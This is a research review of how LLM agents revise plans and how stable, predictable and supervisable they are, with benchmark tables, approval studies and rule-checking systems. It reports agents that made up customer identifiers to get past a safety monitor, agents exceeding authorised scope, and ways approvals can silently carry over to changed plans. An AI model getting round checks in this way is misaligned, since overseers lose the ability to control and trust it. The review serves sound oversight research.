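In *Plan-and-Patch*, Kumar and colleagues measured how much the choice of what to repair matters. Their system changes only the selected region of a plan, which guarantees that the remaining text stays the same but leaves any mistakes there uncorrected. They tested two planners on 175 failed plans for household and crafting tasks. Repairs succeeded less often when a model selected the region from the record of what had happened than when a judge selected it with the help of a correct plan, by 12 percentage points for one planner and 8.6 for the other. They compared two kinds of language model,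 but both repaired the plans, so the results don't show whether replanning from scratch would have worked better.

### Web agents that replan

The agents in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* could choose between repair and replanning. The test used 104 tasks on live websites, each with a short plan based on human annotations. If a subgoal kept failing, the model judged whether its plan could be saved, then either continued from the last successful step or started again. It could make this choice only once. The paper doesn't report results for the two options separately.

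| Measure | Prose: before | Prose: after | PDDL: before | PDDL: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps that match a human step | 70.6% | 65.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Human steps with one exact counterpart | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |

*Results for GPT-5 nano, March 2026. The paper's text puts the first figure at 79.6%, but the table's 70.6% agrees with the 29.4% of steps that it counts as unmatched.*

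After replanning, the agents' plans were less like the human ones, but the agents completed more subgoals and more tasks. A plan can work without resembling the human one. In one task, for example, the agent had to find deals for an amusement park but repeatedly failed to select the park from a menu. A new plan that began with a web search for the park's deals could succeed, even though the human plan had no search step. Matching the human plan did not guarantee success either, since agents given the human plans completed only 36.4% of the tasks.

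Some of the changes may come from how the study measured them. If the model judged its plan salvageable, it was told to list only the remaining steps. Steps it had already completed would then count as missing, which may explain much of the rise from 2.2% to 14.5%. The subgoals also changed with the plan, so an agent could complete a larger share of them by splitting a hard subgoal into easy ones. Such splitting wouldn't explain the rise in completed tasks, but the agents that replanned also got a second attempt, which may have helped regardless of what the new plan contained.

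These figures compare each plan with a human plan, not with the agent's previous plan, so they don't measure stability. An agent could rewrite every step of its plan and match the human plan better than before.

### Disruptions and late requests

In *TripTide*, Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) compared each revised plan with the one it replaced. They gave language models 1,000 itineraries of three, five or seven days, each with a disruption such as a cancelled flight or a closed attraction. They also told the models how severe the disruption was and whether the traveller was "Plan-Bound", wanting few changes, or a "Flexi-Venturer", open to new plans.

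Karmakar and colleagues measured changes in order by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a day's old list of places into the new one, then dividing by the length of the longer list.

| Model | Trip | Change in places and order | Disruptions handled | Plans that pass all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 days | 10.9% | 89.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5 days | 1.9% | 81.8% | 42.0% |
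| GPT-4o | 7 days | 5.6% | 79.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 days | 56.3% | 97.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 days | 28.5% | 82.0% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 days | 24.0% | 88.7% | 16.3% |

On three-day trips, Qwen changed about five times as much of the original plan as GPT-4o did, and a similar share of each model's plans passed. A model that returned the old plan untouched would score 0% for change, the best possible score, so a low score is good only if the model has dealt with the disruption. GPT-4o left about a fifth of the disruptions on seven-day trips unresolved, and at most 42% of its plans passed every check.

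For two other measures in TripTide, Karmakar and colleagues score the old and new plans and take the difference. One score is for how well a plan suits the traveller's interests, and the other is for how close its places are to public transport. Two trips with no places in common can have the same score, so a small difference doesn't show that the model kept the old plan.

Three experts also reviewed 100 revised trips. GPT-4o often substituted a similar attraction nearby and left the rest of the day unchanged. In other cases it made a local change without adjusting later activities. It replaced one evening visit that was impossible after dark with a 19:30 zoo visit.

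A traveller may also add a requirement after the agent has made a plan. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tested this with 120 trips, revealing the requirements either all at once or over two or three turns. GPT-4o stayed within the budget in 63% of trips when the budget came last, but in 47% when another requirement, such as a type of room or cuisine, came after it. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67% and 45%. When the new requirement followed the budget, more plans went from within budget to over it than the reverse.

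In another 134 cases, the late request was only a preference, and it conflicted with the budget. GPT-4o exceeded the budget in 59% of them and Llama in 61.9%. The preference may not have caused all of these failures, because both models often exceeded the budget even when they had every requirement from the start.

In later tests on trips planned over three turns, *ATLAS* (2025) found that an agent using ReAct met all the requirements only 15% to 17% of the time. The ATLAS system, which adds checking, revision and further searches, roughly doubled this rate. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes the task as "revision under commitment", but the score depends only on whether the final plan meets the requirements, so an agent could replace every hotel and restaurant the traveller had already seen without lowering its score.

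*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer and older language models on tasks that included replanning after disruptions. A simulated traveller rated the trips, including how tiring they would be. The models tended to produce feasible but exhausting trips that didn't suit the traveller, a problem that neither a feasibility check nor a count of changes to the plan would detect.

### Changes that nothing called for

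Plan churn is hard to measure when every test case contains a disruption, because some change is then necessary. A cleaner test would count the changes an agent makes when it reviews a plan after an irrelevant event, or after no event at all. If the workshop's caterer confirmed the order, for example, the agent would have no reason to change the projector.

In the 346 single-loss cases that both methods solved in Yuan and colleagues' study, the replanner made nearly six changes per trip beyond the one that was needed. But it never used the old itinerary to build the new one, so this is only indirect evidence of what a language model would do if given the old plan. Paglieri and colleagues' trained agent did have its old plan and often dropped it, but the game kept changing.

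TripTide's experts found that GPT-4o made more edits beyond what the disruption required on five-day trips than on three-day ones. But the automatic measure showed the smallest change of all on five-day trips. It compares only the places and their order, so it would miss a change to the time of a visit, even if the traveller had arranged to meet someone there.

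## Whether changing plans make agents harder to predict and supervise

When an agent changes its plan, its supervisor may no longer be able to predict what it will do next, or the agent may treat approval of the old plan as approval of the new one. Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose the agent organising the workshop tells its manager that it is moving the workshop to Wednesday, and then does so. The manager can predict every step but hasn't agreed to any of them. If the manager has instead approved "any room in the building on Tuesday", the move to room B may be a surprise, but the approval covers it.

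### Predicting what the agent will do next

In 2013, the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable robot movements from legible ones. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly infer the goal from it. For example, a robot arm that reaches for the left of two cups in a wide arc to the left makes its goal obvious early, but an observer who already knew the goal would have expected a straight line.

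In 2019, Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues applied such terms to whole plans. They call behaviour explicable if it fits what the observer believes about the agent and its surroundings, and predictable if the observer can tell from the actions so far how the agent will finish. A manager who hasn't heard that the venue withdrew room A would find the move to room B inexplicable, even though it changes the plan as little as possible. Telling the manager about the withdrawal would make the move explicable without changing the plan.

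Jaime Fisac, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to measure predictability in 2016. They consider an observer who knows the goal and has seen the agent's first few actions, and estimate the probability that this observer would give to the actions that follow. In their model, the observer expects the agent to prefer cheap ways of finishing:

P(ending) = exp(−β × cost of that ending) / sum of exp(−β × cost) over all possible endings

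The higher β is, the more strongly the observer expects the cheapest ending.

Suppose the manager knows that room A is gone and that room B costs €60 more than moving to Wednesday. If these are the only two options and β is 0.02 per euro, the manager gives Wednesday a probability of 77% and room B 23%. The repair, room B, is therefore less predictable, although it changes fewer actions. If the manager also knows about the speaker's €200 ticket and assumes that the agent takes it into account, room B becomes €140 cheaper than Wednesday, and its probability rises to 94%. The prediction changes because the manager has a different view of what the agent counts as a cost, while the plan distances stay the same.

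An agent can change its plan and still be predictable, as long as the observer knows what has happened and how the agent chooses. Fox and colleagues' argument that similar plans are easier to follow applies best to an observer who knows the old plan but not the reason for the change. Plan churn is harder for observers to predict than a response to a failure, because no event has given them reason to expect a change.

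In Fisac and colleagues' experiments, people worked better with robots whose first actions revealed the rest of their plan than with robots that followed the most efficient plan. The experiments did not compare ways of revising a plan.

A planner can also be designed to give up some predictability for shorter travel. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for household robots with up to five independent tasks, such as washing a plate. After each task, the robot updates its estimates of where to find the objects it still needs, calculates the expected travel for every order of the remaining tasks, and starts on the best one. Reasoning with these estimates shortened the robot's travel by about 5.4% compared with a static version of the system. But a person waiting for a clean plate can't tell from the original order when the robot will get to it. The saving is probably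 worthwhile in an empty house but may not be if somebody is cooking.

### Nervous schedules in factories

Manufacturers have long called frequent rescheduling "nervousness". A factory typically works backwards from its schedule for finished goods to the parts it has to make or buy, so a small change in next month's schedule for tables can shift the orders for legs, screws and timber. A supplier may hear one week that an order is urgent and the next week that it can wait.

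A common remedy is to freeze the nearest part of the schedule, so that the planner can change only later parts. V. Sridharan, William Berry and V. Udayabhanu tested this in simulations in 1987. Freezing limited the number of changes, but it could raise production and inventory costs, because the factory had to carry out orders it would otherwise have adjusted.

This research gives a reason to weigh stability against cost, but it measures the effect on the factory's budget, not whether people can keep track of the schedule. It also suggests that an agent should lock some parts of a plan earlier than others. CASPER, the comet-lander planner, locks only activities due to start within seconds. That is enough for a spacecraft, but people who have to travel need much more notice. The workshop agent could lock the date a month ahead and leave the badges open until the day before.

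### How well people judge the plans they approve

Approving a plan protects a supervisor only if they can tell a good plan from a bad one. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 people and an agent built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and carried it out in a simulation. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check and correct each action, do both, or do neither.

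| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result: no involvement | Correct result: involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit-card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Return flight | Correct | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

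*The trust figures are for the 63 participants who could not intervene. They follow from the share who judged each plan correctly.*

These participants trusted the flawed plans almost as often as the correct ones, at an average of 86% compared with 87%. The currency task is the clearest evidence of misplaced trust. Its plan put both exchanges into a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one exchange. The credit-card task is weaker evidence. The researchers rated its plan as flawed, but the agent still got the right result in 78% of runs, so the 79% of participants who trusted it were mostly right.

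Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate. It raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but lowered the average quality of the three plans that were initially correct, because some edits introduced mistakes. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not check the actions. People who could edit the plans reported more mental effort and frustration, and were less confident in the plans.

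Even with a high-quality plan, the agent produced a wrong result in 235 of 717 runs. Almost half of these errors were wrong details, such as an incorrect value for an action, and most of the others were invalid actions. A supervisor who approves the step "book a hotel" has not yet seen the details that can make the result wrong. In the trip task, the agent often picked an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Letting people check each action, without editing the plan, raised the success rate there from 6% to 23%.

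GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and newer models may write better plans, but better writing may also make the remaining flaws harder to spot. The participants could not change a plan once the agent had started on it, so the study doesn't show how people respond to revisions. One participant left most plans unchanged because "they looked fine", and would have preferred to plan, test, observe the result and then plan again.

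### What happens to an approval when the plan changes

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that allows for such revisions. The agent writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before the agent acts. During execution, a language model called the Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the agent needs a new plan. If a new plan is needed, the system returns to the planning stage and asks the user to approve it.

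The protection depends on the Orchestrator recognising that a change amounts to a new plan. A step such as "find the price of annual passes" doesn't specify where to look, so the agent can change its source without changing the step. In a study with 12 users, one participant realised that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. Another found the agent searching for hotels on a blog instead of a travel agency's site.

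Magentic-UI has a second safeguard that doesn't depend on the plan. Developers label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and lets the agent scroll a page without asking. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, another language model decides whether to ask. Under such a rule, the workshop agent would have to ask before paying for room B even if the Orchestrator kept the same plan.

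The 12 participants each supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices. Ten of them changed part of a plan while the agent was working, with varying success. Three wanted changes to the plan to be more visible. But three, including one of the same participants, complained that after asking for a change, they had to approve the plan that contained it.

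Mozannar and colleagues also ran the agent on its own, without users to approve its plans. In WebGames, a set of 53 interactive web puzzles, it replanned in 52.9% of tasks. In each of those tasks, a user who had to approve every new plan would have faced at least one extra request. The rate was high partly because each puzzle shows a password when the agent solves it, so the agent can detect when it has failed and keeps trying. Plans for the other three test sets had a median length of two steps, so a user might have little to read there even if the agent replaced the whole plan.

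Neither this study nor the one on everyday tasks varied how often or how much the agent changed its plans. Both found that people overlook flaws and sometimes want changes to be clearer, but they can't show whether more plan changes make either problem worse. An experiment could test this by showing different groups the same failures and final results and varying only the number of unnecessary revisions. The researchers could then pause the agent and ask people what it would do next and which actions they had approved.

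### Why supervisors may want plans to change

A stable, predictable plan can still be a bad one. The plan for the currency exchanges failed every time the agent followed it without human involvement, though an agent that refused to revise it would have been easy to predict. Supervisors also need agents to change course when told to. One Magentic-UI user added an option during a task and complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Two other participants also said it had failed to integrate their changes.

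Penalties for changing a plan can make this problem worse. Tewari's penalty for each changed action stands in for the burden of oversight, but nobody has measured it, so a developer has to choose its size. If the same penalty applied to changes its supervisor asked for, an agent would have a reason to resist instructions. A developer could avoid this by penalizing only changes the agent makes on its own initiative.

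Companies reported several cases in 2026 of agents exceeding their authorised scope. These reports don't establish that a change of plan was the cause, and an agent can exceed its scope while following its first plan. A supervisor who wants to prevent this needs limits that apply to every plan, including the first.

### Showing changes and asking again

The simplest way to make a revision easier to follow is to show what changed. If the workshop plan has separate fields for the room, date and people involved, a program can compare the old and new versions without a language model. For the move to room B, it could show one changed room and the three actions the change affects. Listing six removed and added actions would give the manager the same facts but make them harder to read.

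A comparison doesn't explain why the plan changed. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) describes a system in which a language model must explain its repairs to factory plans. When a plan breaks a safety rule, such as one part having to move before another, the model receives the plan, the rule and a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. A supervisor could read the model's explanation next to the comparison. But the explanation is also text from a language model and could be plausible and wrong, like the plan for the currency exchanges, so the comparison is the safer basis for a decision.

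An agent that asks for approval again only after large plan changes would interrupt its manager less often, but plan distance is a poor way to decide when it should ask. Suppose the manager requires approval for any change with a distance above 4. If the venue takes back room A for Tuesday morning only, the agent can replace the speaker without asking (a distance of 2), but must ask before moving to room B to keep the speaker (a distance of 6).

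A threshold also lets small changes add up. If the agent replaces the caterer, then the projector supplier and then the badge printer, each revision has a distance of 2 from the plan before it, but the third revision has a distance of 6 from the plan the manager approved. The agent should therefore compare each revision with the last approved plan, because otherwise it could replace every step without asking for approval.

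It would make more sense for the agent to ask the user about particular kinds of change, such as a new date, a higher price or losing someone who has agreed to come. Magentic-UI's participants made such distinctions. Four wanted to approve payments and other high-risk actions, while six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket. When the user has just asked for a change, a program could check whether the new plan differs in any other way and, if not, skip the second approval.

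Tambe's rule for messages between teammates could also help an agent decide whether to ask in borderline cases. If there is a 10% chance that the manager objects and €200 is at stake, going ahead without asking has an expected cost of €20, so an interruption that costs the manager €5 would be justified. But as in a team, an agent that doesn't know about the speaker's ticket will underestimate the harm and stay silent.

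A list of commitments would partly solve this. Each entry could record who relies on what and when they need it, for example "the speaker has a ticket for Tuesday morning". The agent could then change anything else freely, and the manager would need to check only the revisions that affect an entry. Checking these revisions against the list may also be easier than judging whether a whole plan will work. But the ticket can appear on the list only if the speaker or somebody else reports it.

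### Replanning within checked limits

An agent that changes its plan often may still be safe if a program checks every new plan against the same rules. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (August 2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues listed finding an alternative that satisfies the rules after a violation as an open problem. Among the 38 studies they reviewed, they found only one system that did this, and it replaced only a single action. The others blocked the action or stopped.

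If a monitor only blocks unsafe actions, the agent may look for a way around the rule. In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When they could not proceed by permitted means, they made up customer identifiers to get past the checks. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as "Very Low" because it comes from a single study of two models in one kind of task. They suggest that repeated refusals may put a model in situations that were rare in its training, but no study they reviewed had tested this.

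Some systems repair a plan and check the result before the agent acts. GAVEL simulates a household robot's plan on a model of its surroundings. If the robot isn't close enough to an object to grasp it, a program can insert the missing movement without consulting a language model. The program returns the plan to the language model only if the correction requires more understanding, and only a limited number of times. It also checks that the robot closes any container it has opened and switches off dangerous appliances. With a small language model, Qwen3-8B, GAVEL raised the success rate on single tasks from 41.2% to 91.8%.

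*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a later system, checks plans both before and during execution. The researchers use a language model to turn a company's written policy into formal rules, then correct the rules by hand. The agent's plan is a flowchart whose branches depend on the results of earlier actions. Before the agent starts, a program called Dafny checks that every action has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the rules.

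In their example, an airline lets customers cancel a reservation within 24 hours of booking if they haven't flown yet. The agent's first plan checks the time but not whether the customer has flown. Dafny detects the omission, and the planner has up to eight attempts to correct the plan. If none passes every check, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan.

A separate monitor then checks each action just before the agent takes it. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for another branch in its plan. *Soteria* therefore offers a verified way to recover only if the original plan contains one. Otherwise, the agent has to rely on its own reasoning, although the monitor still checks whatever it tries next.

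The system makes a new plan after every message from the customer. It broke none of its rules in 207 tasks with any of four language models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88.0% of airline tasks, compared with 52.0% completed without a violation when nothing enforced the rules. A system can therefore replan often and still obey strict limits, at least in tasks whose rules are clear enough to formalise.

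| Version of the system | GPT-5.4-mini: no violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: no violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Plan checked before execution | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Checked plan built from standard parts | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| The same, with the monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

*Share of 50 airline tasks. Success means completing the task without a violation.*

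Checking the plan in advance prevented few violations by itself, because the agent didn't always follow the plan. So a manager who approves a verified plan can rely on it only if something also checks that the agent's actions stay within the rules.

The perfect record is partly by design, because the monitor blocks any action that would break the rules the researchers use to count violations. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while reviewing the results. The test provides little evidence about harms that no rule covers. Strict limits can also leave tasks unfinished. On a set of long computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without enforcement and 18.6% with *Soteria*. Without enforcement, however, it broke the rules in more than half of the tasks it completed.

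Writing the rules is a weak point for all such systems. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL captured the intended meaning. A plan can pass every check and still break the policy if the formal version of the policy is wrong. *Soteria* took its researchers a few hours of work for each set of tasks, which a large airline could easily spare but the organisers of a single workshop might not.

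Rules of this kind could also stop an approval from carrying over. *Soteria*'s rules can require one action to come before another and to concern the same reservation. A similar rule could require the workshop agent, before it cancels a speaker, to have asked the manager for approval, named that speaker and received the answer "yes". The manager's approval for cancelling one speaker would then not allow the agent to cancel another, no matter how often it replanned. Including the date and price in the rule would make the approval more specific.

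If no plan satisfies every rule, someone has to decide which rule to relax. *VeriPlan* (2025) leaves this to the user. It checks a plan against the user's rules and gives the language model up to three attempts to satisfy them. If all three fail, it asks the user to change or relax the rules. For the workshop, the manager could then choose between a higher budget and a different day. An agent that relaxed the rules itself could return a plan that passed every check but broke the manager's original limits.
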